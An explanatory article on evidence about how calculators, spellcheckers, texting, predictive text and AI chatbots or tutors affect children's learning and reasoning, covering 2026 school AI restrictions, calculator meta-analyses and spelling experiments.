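# How calculators, spellcheckers, GPS, search engines and AI tutors affect children's developing reasoning skills

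## What it would mean for a tool to stunt a child's reasoning

A cognitive tool is a device or program that does part of a mental task. Calculators do arithmetic, spellcheckers catch misspellings, GPS navigation finds routes, and search engines supply facts that people would otherwise have to remember. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, children have also had programs that write essays, solve problems and explain things in ordinary language. Critics worry that children who rely on these tools while still learning will be less able to think without them. Researchers have about fifty years of evidence on calculators in classrooms, but only a few years on AI chatbots and tutors.

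### The dispute in 2026

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York City barred it for the school year in elementary and middle schools, with exceptions for some pupils with disabilities and some English learners. The rule affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). High schools may use a handful of approved programs, in no more than five classes per school. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for pupils of all ages on district-owned devices. Los Angeles had also blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York in January 2023, but leaders in both districts softened their position within the year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

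The new policies responded to parents' worries. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that New York's decision felt like a "knee-jerk reaction", and that poorer children would suffer while better-off ones learned to use the technology anyway. Many teachers see merit on both sides. *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It* (Menard, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll of 545 teachers in which 54% said AI makes it harder for students to develop critical thinking, and 78% wanted schools to teach responsible use of it.

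It matters which AI programs a school district bans. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor interviewed in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), thinks districts mostly have in mind programs that will write a pupil's essay or solve a maths problem outright. *No AI until high school* (Taitt, 2026) reports that New York's rule also covers AI tutors. An answer-giving chatbot supplies the solution when a pupil asks for it, while a guided tutor gives hints, questions and feedback and leaves the solution to the pupil. The same AI model can run either kind of program, so a finding about "AI" in schools means little unless we know which kind the pupils had.

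On September 8 the OECD published the latest results of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. In the foreword, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, wrote that learning takes a "productive cognitive struggle" and that AI, if schools get it right, becomes "a scaffold, not a crutch". A scaffold is temporary, so the metaphor implies testing what children can do once the AI is gone, which PISA did not do. Pupils who used chatbots for tasks such as summarising texts had lower science scores on average, and *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (The Star, 2026) presented this as some of the broadest evidence yet of possible harm. But the gap may reflect selection, meaning that pupils who chose to use chatbots already differed from those who did not. They may, for example, have been weaker readers to begin with.

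Defenders of AI in schools answer that adults said the same about calculators. The *Scientific American* opinion article *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* cites a mid-1970s survey in which 72% of respondents, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh graders. One professor at the time asked what pupils would do when the battery ran out. Mathematics teaching survived and, according to the article, became broader and more creative. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words", but the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2025) rejects the comparison in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*.

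In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) think comparing chatbots to calculators is useful up to a point. They divide work with a tool into three stages, in which the pupil decides what to put in, the tool transforms it, and the pupil interprets the result. A calculator takes over only the middle stage, so someone using one to split a bill still has to know which numbers to add and why to divide next. A chatbot can do all three stages. The history of calculators is therefore good evidence about tools that take over one step of reasoning, but much weaker evidence about a tool that can take over every step. The defenders' reply also assumes that calculators did no harm, which itself needs evidence.

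### Three different claims

People who say that a tool stunts a child's reasoning may mean that the child learns less of the skill the tool performs, so that a pupil who always has a calculator might stay poor at long division. They may mean more broadly that general reasoning or self-control develops less, so that the same pupil also struggles to follow an argument in history or stick with a dull task. Or they may mean that the shortfall remains after the tool is gone. The word "stunt" suggests this last meaning, since a stunted plant does not catch up.

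Each claim needs its own evidence. To show a shortfall in one skill, researchers have to test pupils on that skill without the tool and compare them with similar pupils who learned without it. To show a general shortfall, they have to use tasks that the tool never did for the child. Such tasks test for transfer, which is improvement on tasks that a person has not practised. It is called near transfer if the new tasks resemble the practised ones and far transfer if they do not. Tests of executive function, the mental abilities that control attention and action, also bear on the general claim. To show that a shortfall lasts, researchers have to test the children again months or years later, because many gains and losses in education shrink once the treatment ends, a pattern called fade-out. A study that measures the same people repeatedly over such a period is called a longitudinal study.

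Most studies of cognitive tools measure particular skills, such as arithmetic, spelling, memory for a route or marks in a school subject. Few measure reasoning itself, and few follow children for long. Voinea and colleagues point out that there are no longitudinal studies yet of chatbots' long-term effects. So a good experiment can show that children learned less algebra with a chatbot without showing whether they reason less well.

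A shortfall in one skill is not always worth preventing. Pupils today cannot use a slide rule or a table of logarithms, and few people see this as a problem. A shortfall matters more when later learning builds on the skill, or when people need it and the tool is unavailable.

### Assisted performance and unassisted skill

Assisted performance is how well someone does a task with a tool, and unassisted skill is how well they do it later without the tool. A tool can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose two classes begin a unit on fractions with the same average score. For two weeks, one class practises with a chatbot that gives answers and the other with pencil and paper. A week later, both take a test without tools.

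| | Test before the unit | Practice work | Test a week later, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot class | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Pencil-and-paper class | 40 | 60 | 62 |

The chatbot raises assisted performance by 30 points (90 against 60) and lowers unassisted skill by 12 points (50 against 62). A teacher who saw only the practice work would think the chatbot class was far ahead. A teacher who tested only the chatbot class, before and after, would see a ten-point gain and might conclude that the chatbot had helped. The harm is visible only in a comparison with the class that worked without it. The chatbot pupils did not lose skill, but they gained less than they would have without the chatbot.

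Studies use tests with different scales, so researchers convert the results into effect sizes. They divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the chatbot class scores 12 points lower on the fractions test and the SD is 20 points, the deficit is 0.6 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the chatbot class would beat only about 27 of every 100 pupils in the other class. With a deficit of 0.2 SD, the figure would be about 42. No teacher would notice a gap that small in one child, though it could matter across a whole country.

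Actual studies have found both losses and gains. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials that tested people without AI after they had worked with it. Trials with a total of 1,222 adults found a loss of about 0.42 SD, while a trial with 211 students found a gain of 0.27 SD. Comparing effect sizes across studies takes some care. The same 12 points would count as 1.2 SD in a group with a standard deviation of only 10 points, and a gain of 0.3 SD on questions copied from the practice sheet is a smaller achievement than the same gain on unfamiliar problems.

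### Offloading and desirable difficulty

Easier practice can lead to less learning partly because of cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Technology can change the way children think* (Aizza, 2026) reports that children of four or five already turn an object by hand to avoid having to imagine the turn, and that by about ten to twelve they offload selectively, when a task calls for it.

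Offloading often helps, because storing one thing outside the head lets a person give more attention to the next. The drawback is that the person learns the offloaded material less well. Aizza reports that children as young as five, like adults, study information less and are more likely to forget it when they know it will be available later.

How much this matters depends on which effort the tool removes. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes performance, which anyone can observe during or just after practice, from learning, a relatively permanent change that supports later use of the skill in new settings. The review shows that either can improve without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day and gave one group no food at the end until day 11. Until then, those rats made as many errors as rats that never got food.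 Once food appeared, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food every day, which showed that they had been learning the maze all along.

Good performance can also hide poor learning. Practising one thing in a single stretch usually improves performance in the short run, while spreading the practice out usually produces learning that lasts longer. In a study the British Postal Service commissioned on how to train its workers to type new postcodes, those whose practice was more spread out learned the keystrokes more effectively. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) argued that trainers tended to assume, mistakenly, that whatever speeds improvement during training will also help people afterwards.

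Psychologists call this kind of helpful obstacle a desirable difficulty. It makes practice feel harder but often makes the learning last longer. Recalling a fact, noticing a mistake and correcting it all feel like a struggle. Fan argues that they are also part of how a skill forms, so an assistant that does them by default takes away some of the learning. This is the best theoretical reason to worry about chatbots that give answers.

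Not every task should be hard, because a beginner who cannot get past an obstacle learns little from it. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan describes, students who received direct feedback had nearly three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those who received only prompts to reflect on it. A tool that removes a useless obstacle may leave a child with more skill, but we cannot identify useless obstacles in advance from theory alone.

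### Why findings about adults do not settle the matter

An adult who has used a calculator for twenty years may well have become slow at mental arithmetic, but that differs from a child never learning it. Fan separates people who use AI to apply an ability they already have from people whose ability is still forming. The adult can usually relearn arithmetic faster than they first learned it, while a child who never learned it has to start from the beginning. The adult can also often tell when an answer on the screen looks wrong, using knowledge they gained before they relied on a calculator.

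Because of these differences, findings about adults may understate the risk to children. They could also overstate it, because children at school regularly practise and sit tests without the tool, whereas an adult at work may not do so for years. A study of adults alone cannot show which is true.

Adults who are beginners at something are a closer comparison to children. Fan counts a professional learning an unfamiliar programming library as someone whose skill is still forming, at least in that domain. But this person already has an adult's reading ability, general knowledge and self-control. The claim that a tool harms general reasoning is about how children develop those abilities, so experiments on adults cannot test it directly.

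### How a tool could change what a child learns

A tool could reduce learning in several ways, each clearest with a different tool. A calculator can cut the amount of practice a child gets. A spellchecker can correct a mistake that the child never noticed making, and Voinea and colleagues suggest that long use might also lead people to spell less carefully, since the program will catch errors later. People who follow GPS directions may remember the streets less well because they pay less attention to how they connect. Search engines can lead people to mistake easy access to a fact for knowledge of it. A computer at home can take time away from reading, homework or sleep. And a child who is used to instant answers from a chatbot may give up sooner on a hard problem.

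Tools can also help children learn more. A program can point out a wrong step within seconds, which a teacher with thirty pupils often cannot do. It can also take over routine work so that a child can concentrate on the harder part of a problem, as reformers in the 1970s hoped calculators would do. One tool can have several of these effects at once, and they can differ from pupil to pupil. A study that finds no average effect may therefore include some children whom the tool helped and others whom it held back.

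## Calculators and the practice that arithmetic needs

Almost all the research on calculators in schools measured arithmetic, so the claim that calculators did no harm applies mainly to arithmetic. Children have to memorise surprisingly few arithmetic facts. Bernett (2021), in *Memory for Arithmetic Facts Learned by Rote Memorization Versus via Algorithmic Computation*, counts 36 additions and 28 multiplications, excluding those that follow from a rule (anything times one) or from another fact (12 − 7 from 5 + 7). Children typically need four years or more to master these facts, and some never do, although they learn thousands of words in the same period.

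### From counting to remembering

Most children begin by counting. Asked for 3 + 6, a five-year-old may hold up three fingers, then six more, and count them all. Later the child learns to save work by starting from the larger number and counting on: seven, eight, nine. Children also learn to build new answers from facts they know, getting 6 + 7 by adding one to 6 + 6. They go through a similar sequence with multiplication. A child might first find 6 × 4 by adding four sixes, later by adding 4 to 5 × 4, and eventually just remember that it is 24. These methods overlap for years, and a child may remember 2 × 3 but count on for 9 + 4 in the same lesson.

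Each time a child works out an answer, the problem and the answer come to mind together, and the link between them grows stronger. Trying to remember an answer, which psychologists call retrieval practice, also strengthens memory for it, usually more than rereading does. Number facts are hard to remember partly because they interfere with one another. Bernett cites a 1928 tally of 5,400 multiplication errors, in which 91% of the wrong answers were correct answers to some other problem, as when a child says that 7 × 8 is 42, the answer to 7 × 6.

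Children need to recall these facts quickly as well as correctly. Educators call instant recall automaticity. Simplifying 45/63 is easy for a pupil who sees at once that both numbers are multiples of 9, but a pupil who has to add up nines to find this out may never get as far as simplifying the fraction.

A child who keys 7 × 8 into a calculator and reads 56 doesn't try to remember or work out the answer. The child still sees the problem and the answer together, and the answer is nearly always right. Each problem is less useful as practice, but the child can get through more of them in a lesson, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

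### One lesson with third-graders

Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes the experiment that comes closest to this question, which Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz published the same year. Third-graders (aged eight or nine) spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out each answer themselves, and others read it from a calculator. All of them checked their answers with a calculator, so those who worked out the answers themselves could find their mistakes. The children then took a test that included problems they had not practised.

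During practice, the calculator group finished more problems with fewer errors. On the test, among children who knew few multiplication facts, those who had worked out the answers scored higher than those who had read them off the calculator. This advantage shrank as prior knowledge rose, and the two kinds of practice worked equally well for children who already knew a fair number of facts. Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should first learn to calculate on their own, and that using calculators after that is "a fine thing to do".

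Prior knowledge probably matters because a child who knows 7 × 8 can think of 56 before the calculator displays it, and so still practises remembering, while a child who does not know it can only copy the answer. An experiment on adults fits this explanation. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* (McNamara and Healy, 1998) found that producing the answers themselves helped people only with difficult multiplication problems, which they had not already memorised.

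One class period is short, and many of the children had never used a calculator before, so some may have been playing with a new gadget. Bernett's more basic objection is that the test had no time limit, so a child who had practised working out answers could work them out again without remembering any. She makes the same criticism of McNamara's earlier experiment, *Effects of Prior Knowledge on the Generation Advantage* (1995), in which children either computed answers or read them from a calculator. The children who knew little may therefore have become better at computing and no better at recall. Better computing is still useful, but it differs from the fluency that later mathematics requires.

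Bernett also thinks these experiments compared working out an answer with a weak alternative. People learning from flashcards try to remember the answer before turning the card over, but people reading a calculator display don't have to. In her own four experiments, undergraduates learned facts about an invented operation, such as 8 # 3 = 134. One group knew the rule (add the two numbers, multiply by ten, then add their product) and computed each answer. The other group never saw the rule and learned the answers as if from flashcards. Bernett then gave everyone two seconds per problem, enough time to remember an answer but not to compute it. Immediately after practice, the flashcard group did better.

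Her later experiments suggest that computing may still lead to better recall in the long run. People who know the rule can work out an answer they have forgotten, and seeing it again refreshes their memory. A child who can add eights can work out 7 × 8 again, but a child who has only ever read 56 from a display needs the calculator to get it back.

Bernett also describes an experiment by Pyke and LeFevre in which people had two seconds to remember an answer and used a calculator only if they failed. They learned as well as people who computed every answer. If the same holds for children, a teacher could let pupils use calculators as long as they made a real attempt to remember the answer first, though pupils may not do this unprompted.

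### What happened in whole classrooms

Pupils use calculators in class for months, alongside explanation, homework and written exercises, so the harm seen in a single lesson could disappear or grow. Researchers ran well over a hundred classroom comparisons between 1969 and 2000, and several have combined the results in meta-analyses, which statistically pool effect sizes from many studies.

The best-known meta-analysis of calculator use in schools is Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), which he published in shorter form with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. He took 529 effect sizes from 79 reports, mostly doctoral dissertations. In a typical study, one group of pupils used calculators in ordinary mathematics lessons while another had the same lessons without them. Pupils of average ability who had used calculators did better with paper and pencil,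 in both exercises and problem solving, in every grade except Grade 4. In that grade, when pupils are nine or ten, Hembree found that sustained use "appears to damage students' basic skills".

American schools at the time generally expected pupils to master all the multiplication facts in Grade 4, so the account of practice above would predict harm in that grade. But Hembree looked at many grades separately, and one bad result among a dozen could be chance. A smaller 1997 meta-analysis by Brian Smith, covering 24 later studies, found neither gain nor loss in Grades 4 to 6. The Grade 4 finding is not firmly established, but it is a reason for caution with children who are learning their tables.

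*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated Hembree's work with 53 studies from 1983 to 2000. A journal published a version of the analysis in 2003. Like Hembree, Ellington separated studies that took calculators away for the final test from those that let the calculator group keep them. The table gives her average effect sizes in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean that the calculator group did better.

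| Skill | Pupils | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Low ability | +0.30 | +0.51 |
| Computation | Mixed ability | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Computation | High ability | −0.31 | counted with mixed ability |
| Understanding of concepts | Mixed ability | +0.06 (all pupils together) | +0.16 |
| Problem solving | Mixed ability, Grades 6–12 | +0.12 (all pupils together) | +0.20 |

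Gains are larger when pupils can use calculators on the test, because a pupil asked for 47 × 38 then only has to press the right keys. In mixed-ability classes, the gain in computation was 0.32 SD with calculators and 0.08 SD without them, and Ellington could not distinguish the smaller gain from zero. A single average for "calculators" therefore mixes performance with a calculator and unassisted skill.

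Roberts had noticed the same pattern twenty years earlier in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980), a review of 34 studies. He found that calculators helped pupils with computation, especially when they could also use them on the test, but he found little evidence that calculators helped pupils' understanding.

Ellington's results by ability are harder to interpret. Low-ability pupils who had used calculators did 0.30 SD better without them than classmates who had not used them, while high-ability pupils appear to have done 0.31 SD worse. The single-lesson experiment, in which calculators held back the children who knew least, may have had a different result because it concerned different pupils. Nearly 70% of Ellington's studies included pupils in Grades 8 to 12, who had met the multiplication tables years before, so a low-ability pupil in her data was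 often a teenager who had long struggled with arithmetic. A calculator may help such a pupil follow a lesson on percentages, but this is weak evidence about its effect on an eight-year-old who is meeting 7 × 8 for the first time.

Neither the low-ability nor the high-ability result is solid. Ellington dropped extreme values before averaging. Among low-ability pupils she dropped a result of −1.09 SD, the worst for calculators, and averaged the remaining seven. Among high-ability pupils she dropped a result of +0.87 SD, the best for calculators, and averaged the remaining ten, which ranged from −1.33 to +0.54. Each exclusion moved the average further from zero. The high-ability results also varied so much that she reported their average only as a description and did not test it. Her data don't settle whether calculators harmed able pupils, so her main conclusion, that pupils of all ability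 levels keep their paper-and-pencil skills, is too confident.

The original studies had weaknesses that pooling their results cannot fix. Ellington excluded no report for a flawed design, and the studies were quasi-experiments, in which researchers did not assign pupils to groups strictly by chance and often compared existing classes. If one class of 25 uses calculators and another does not, the comparison is partly between two teachers, and treating it as a comparison of 50 separate pupils makes the result look more certain than it is. Marilyn Suydam, who ran a calculator information centre at Ohio State University, had complained of poor designs, small samples and short trials in her first review in 1976.

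A stricter review of the evidence, published in 2008 by the presidentially appointed US National Mathematics Advisory Panel, found less benefit. According to a summary by Learning Forward (2009), a professional association for teacher training, the panel found that calculators had little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods of a year or less. The panel relied on eleven studies that met its standards, only one of which was less than twenty years old. It also warned that children's fluency will suffer if calculators keep them from learning facts such as the multiplication tables to the point of instant recall. The panel based this warning on the theory of practice set out above, since it had no long-term trial to cite.

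In England, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that tests teaching methods, published a review of mathematics teaching in 2018. According to *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, calculators can improve calculation and problem solving if teachers use them thoughtfully. The charity advised that primary pupils should use them regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils should have them more often so that they learn to judge when a calculator is worth using.

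### Children who grew up with calculators

Two projects gave young children calculators for years. The Calculator-Aware Number project, which the mathematics educator Hilary Shuard directed in England and Wales from 1986 to 1989, let children from about the age of six use a calculator whenever they liked. Their teachers did not teach standard written methods, such as subtraction in columns, and spent more time on mental arithmetic and on having children investigate how numbers behave.

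Kenneth Ruthven, of the University of Cambridge, later compared pupils in schools that had taken part with pupils in nearby schools that had not. At seven, more of the children in the former project schools did very well in mathematics, and more did badly. By eleven, the differences in overall attainment had largely gone, but the project-school pupils were readier to calculate in their heads and used more efficient mental methods. Relying on a calculator therefore did not stop these children from learning to calculate, although the results at seven suggest that a loosely structured start suited some much better than others.

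In the early 1990s, Susie Groves and Kaye Stacey led the Calculators in Primary Mathematics project, which gave children in six Melbourne schools calculators when they started school and let them keep using them as they moved up. By Grades 3 and 4, these children did better than earlier pupils of the same schools on a range of number tasks, including mental computation and work with large numbers, decimals and negative numbers. Groves and Stacey found no sign that the calculators had harmed other skills. Five-year-olds who kept adding one on a calculator, or counted down past zero, met numbers they would not otherwise have seen for years.

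Neither project randomly assigned schools to use calculators. Schools that agree to give every infant a calculator probably have confident teachers and a head who likes new ideas, so their pupils might have done well anyway. Groves and Stacey reduced this selection bias by comparing children with earlier pupils of the same school, but that comparison can't separate the effect of calculators from other changes in the school over those years. Both projects also changed the teaching. The English one reduced written work and added mental arithmetic, and the added practice alone could explain why Ruthven's older pupils were good at it. The projects show that children can have calculators from the start and still learn to calculate, at least with teachers who plan for it.

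### When England took calculators out of the tests

Governments sometimes change calculator rules for everyone at once, which might seem to make the effects of calculators easier to isolate. Until 2013, pupils in England could use a calculator on one of the two written papers in the national mathematics tests they sit at eleven. From 2014, the government banned calculators from the tests. Ministers argued that children were using them before they had mastered mental and written arithmetic.

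The effect of the change is very hard to isolate because it applied to every state school in the country, which left no comparison group. A new national curriculum with more written arithmetic and earlier mastery of the multiplication tables also began that autumn, and new tests with a different scoring scale followed in 2016. If eleven-year-olds became better at arithmetic after 2014, the cause could be any of the calculator rule, the curriculum and the extra practice that teachers gave for the new papers. Marks on the last calculator paper also measure something different from marks on the first papers without one, because they include what pupils could do with a calculator's help. The government would have learned far more by removing calculators from a random half of schools a year early.

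### For whom "no harm" holds

The reassuring summary is well supported for ordinary pupils in mixed classes. Ellington found an average gain of 0.07 SD on basic skills tested without calculators among mixed-ability pupils in kindergarten to Grade 5, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.02 to +0.16. Taken at face value, this interval rules out all but a trivial average loss. It is probably too narrow because it was calculated from weak studies, but a large harm to the typical child would have been difficult to miss across three decades of research.

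There is little evidence on how calculators affect the youngest children. Ellington found one study each for kindergarten and Grade 1 and none for Grade 2, and Hembree had few studies for these grades, when children move from counting to recalling their first sums. Ellington advised teachers to limit calculators in these grades to experiment and play, because children of that age are mainly learning basic computation. Most of what researchers know about this age comes from the Melbourne schools.

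Children in the studies also used calculators much less than readers today might assume. In 1982 Suydam reported that fewer than a fifth of American elementary teachers allowed them during mathematics lessons. A pupil in a calculator class usually had parents and previous teachers who insisted on paper, and may have done homework by hand. The comparisons therefore measure the effect of giving calculators to children who already practised arithmetic a good deal. They do not show what would happen to a child who had stopped practising altogether.

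How teachers used calculators also made a difference. In Hembree's studies, pupils mostly used them to do sums and check written work. In two-thirds of Ellington's, teachers made them part of the lesson, for example to explore a pattern that would take too long to work out by hand. Some researchers also wrote special materials for calculator lessons. In seven such results on problem solving, with calculators allowed on the test, the average gain was 0.71 SD. But the comparison classes had neither the calculators nor the new materials, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the calculators.

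Supporters of calculators often argue that long computations distract pupils from the problem itself. Henry Kepner, a former president of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, told The Hechinger Report that a pupil who has worked through messy numbers may have forgotten the question by the time they reach an answer. This is a good argument for giving a calculator to a fifteen-year-old working on compound interest, but a poor one for giving it to an eight-year-old who has been set 7 × 8, because the computation is what the younger pupil's lesson is meant to teach.

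Very few researchers checked whether the results lasted. Only three of Ellington's 53 studies retested pupils, after gaps of two to twelve weeks. Their four results on basic skills without calculators averaged −0.14 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to +0.11, which includes both a small gain and a loss large enough to worry any school. Ellington found only three results on transfer to other kinds of problem, too few to analyse. After fifty years of calculators, there is good evidence about arithmetic at the end of a term, but hardly any about whether using them in primary school affects how well pupils reason as teenagers.

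## Spellcheckers, autocorrect and learning from mistakes

Unlike a calculator, which supplies an answer before the child has tried to find one, a spellchecker acts only after the child has tried to spell the word. A child who types with one therefore still practises spelling. The tool matters once the child has made a mistake and might learn from it.

### How children learn to spell

Children start spelling by turning sounds into letters. A six-year-old who wants to write "stop" says the word slowly and writes a letter for each sound. This doesn't always work, because one sound often has several spellings. Bosman and colleagues calculated in 2006 that Dutch is 84.5% consistent from letters to sounds, but only 36.8% consistent from sounds to letters.

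For many words, then, a child also has to remember the particular letters, and psychologists call this memory a stored word form. Children build these memories by reading and writing. Older children can also use a word's structure, since related words often keep the same letters even when the sounds differ, as "sign" and "signal" do.

A child who misspells a word for months without being told is practising the mistake. To replace it, the child has to find out that the spelling is wrong, see or work out the right one, and notice where the two differ. Different spelling tools take over different steps.

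### One misspelling, three tools

A ten-year-old who types "definately" has made a sensible mistake, because the misspelled vowel sounds like an indistinct "uh" that could be spelled with almost any vowel letter.

A checker that only flags errors puts a red line under the word, so the child knows that something is wrong but has to find the faulty letter and replace it herself. If the word is "definitely", she may try "definetely", see that the line is still there, and try again, or she may remember "finite" and get it right. Searching her memory like this is the kind of retrieval practice that helps with number facts, but she will be stuck if she has no idea how the word is spelled.

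A spellchecker that suggests corrections might list "definitely", "defiantly" and "definitively". The child only has to recognise the right word, which is easier than producing it. If she picks "defiantly", the red line disappears, but the sentence now means something else.

When a child types "definately" and presses the space bar, autocorrect changes it to "definitely". If she is looking at the keyboard, she may never find out that she made a mistake, and she may write "definately" on paper the next day. But the screen now shows the correct spelling, and she may take it in when she rereads her work. With the other two tools, she might have left the error uncorrected.

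### What people learn from corrections

Among experiments with young children, *Learning to spell in second grade using the spelling checker* (2007) comes closest to this comparison. Dutch second-graders, who are about seven or eight, typed words on a computer. Some got no feedback, some were told only whether each word was right, and some also got suggested corrections. The children without feedback improved, which suggests that typing the words was useful practice, but both kinds of feedback led to substantially more improvement.

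Suggestions helped more with native Dutch words than with borrowed words, and the checker's suggestions were also much better for native words. Children often get bad suggestions because they tend to spell words by sound, which can produce spellings far from the correct ones. Downs's *KidSpell* presents a sound-based checker that corrected children's errors more accurately than existing programs. Pictures and audio also helped children find the word they meant in a list. Both results concern performance with the tool's help.

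Other experiments have looked at people learning a foreign language. Lin, Liu and Paas (2017) compared students of English who had a red underline, a drop-down list of corrections, a dictionary or no help. All three aids made the students better at spotting the errors later, even in a new context. The list and the dictionary also helped them correct the errors, and this advantage over the unaided group persisted on a delayed test. The researchers concluded that more effort spent searching for the right word went with better learning. *Effects of digital dictionary format on incidental acquisition* (Liu, Fan and Paas, 2014) reported a similar result with 45 Taiwanese students of English. Students who had to type words into a digital dictionary took longer to look them up than those who could click on them, but did better on a surprise spelling test.

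The most direct evidence that invisible correction teaches less comes from adults. Blazquez-Carretero and Woore (2021), in *Can a 'pedagogical' spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?*, randomly assigned 107 adult learners of Spanish to use a spellchecker designed for teaching, Microsoft Word's spellchecker, or no spellchecker while they transcribed short texts on five consecutive days. The group with the teaching spellchecker improved most by a large margin. Word's spellchecker also reduced errors, but the improvement was in spellings that it did not autocorrect.

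Fleming (2019), in *Tools That Teach Too*, found less difference between the tools. In five small experiments, adults copied passages full of misspelled words and corrected them, first without help, then with a tool, then without help again. In the first experiment, with 18 university students, those who used Word's spellchecker left about 37% fewer errors on the final test than those who used its autocorrect. But autocorrect missed more errors while the students were using it, so they saw fewer correct spellings. When Fleming built a version that reliably supplied the right word and tested it on 22 online workers, the difference disappeared. The estimate was imprecise, though, with a plausible range from 14% fewer correct words with the spellchecker to 25% more.

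In a third experiment, 56 adults practised hard words from a spelling contest. Those who had used either tool later spelled roughly twice as many words correctly as those who had used neither. The tools gave them spellings they did not know, while the unaided group could only guess.

Fleming's last experiment compared different ways of correcting misspellings. One version of autocorrect highlighted each word it had changed, following a design by Arif, Sylla and Mazalek (2016), who had argued that automatic correction denies writers the chance to review the word and find the mistake. Another version deleted the misspelling, and the user had to retype the whole word. A third showed the right spelling beside the wrong one, and the user had to fix the wrong letters by hand. A comparison group copied a text with no errors in it. Only the people who fixed the letters by hand learned more than the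 copiers, perhaps because this method forces people to look at where the two spellings differ.

These adults knew that the passages contained errors, their only task was to correct them, and they took the final test in the same session. A child writing a story is thinking about the story and is much less likely to look back at a word that has changed. Fleming's experiments therefore probably underestimate how much invisible correction hinders learning in everyday writing, but nobody has tested this on children.

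### Trusting the checker

Spellcheckers can also make people less careful. In 2005 the information systems researcher Dennis Galletta and his colleagues had 65 undergraduate and graduate students edit a business letter, some with Word's spelling and grammar checker on and others with it off. The letter contained errors that the software flagged, errors it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and correct passages it flagged by mistake.

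The software helped students fix the errors it flagged, and those with lower verbal test scores caught up with the rest. But it also led both groups to introduce errors into correct passages. With the checker on, students with higher verbal scores left nearly twice as many of the errors that the software missed, and lost their advantage over the others. They apparently assumed that text without a coloured line was correct.

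All of these subjects were adults, and the experiment measured their editing while the software was running, so it does not show that they became worse editors afterwards. Children have less knowledge to help them spot a checker's mistakes, so they may be easier to mislead. But trusting the checker also does them less harm, because they would miss many of the errors anyway.

For children who struggle with writing, the help can outweigh these problems. Morphy and Graham (2012), in *Word processing programs and weaker writers/readers*, pooled 27 studies of weaker writers in Grades 1 to 12. Pupils who used word processors, some of which included spellcheckers, scored about 0.52 SD higher on writing quality and about 0.61 SD higher on spelling, punctuation and grammar. The gain in correctness is mainly in what pupils can do with the software's help. But a child who stops worrying about every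 word may write more, which is also practice.

### Did texting damage spelling?

Most studies found that children who used more textisms, which are text-message abbreviations such as "CU L8R", were better spellers. Many adults in the 2000s had feared that textisms would ruin children's spelling, but writing "anuva fing" for "another thing" takes some skill at hearing the sounds in words.

Plester, Wood and Bell (2008), in *Txt msg n school literacy*, found that 11- and 12-year-olds who sent three or more text messages a day scored lower on reasoning tests than those who sent none. Existing differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

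*The effect of text messaging on 9- and 10-year-old children's reading, spelling* (Wood, Jackson and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that used random assignment to deal with selection. The researchers recruited 114 children from 12 schools in the English Midlands, none of whom had ever owned a mobile phone, and randomly gave half of those in each class a basic phone that could only send and receive texts. Over ten weeks, these children had the phones at weekends and during the half-term holiday. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly on any test of reading, spelling or awareness of the sounds in words.

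The experiment was large enough to detect serious damage, but it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 SD. The children also lost interest, sending about 45 messages each in the first week and fewer than six in the last. Among those with phones, heavier users of textisms had better spelling at the end, even after Wood and colleagues controlled for IQ and earlier spelling. But the children chose how to write their messages, so this result, unlike the comparison between the groups, is only a correlation.

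*A longitudinal study of children's text messaging and literacy development* (2011), which followed 119 children aged 8 to 12 for a school year, also suggests that textisms may help spelling. Children who used more textisms at the start of the year were better spellers at the end, after allowing for their initial spelling ability, while early spelling did not predict later use of textisms. But the link fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers allowed for how quickly children could name pictures, a measure of how fast they retrieve the sounds of words. Children who are good at this may simply be quicker both to invent textisms and to learn spellings.

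### Predictive text

Children have to invent spellings when they write textisms, but predictive text does some of the spelling for them by guessing a word from the first few key presses. Waldron, Wood and Kemp (2016), in *Use of predictive text in text messaging*, followed primary pupils, secondary pupils and university students for a year. Secondary pupils who used predictive text made more genuine spelling errors in their messages than non-users. However, weak spellers may have been more likely to turn it on, and how consistently pupils used it over the year was unrelated to their spelling or understanding of grammar.

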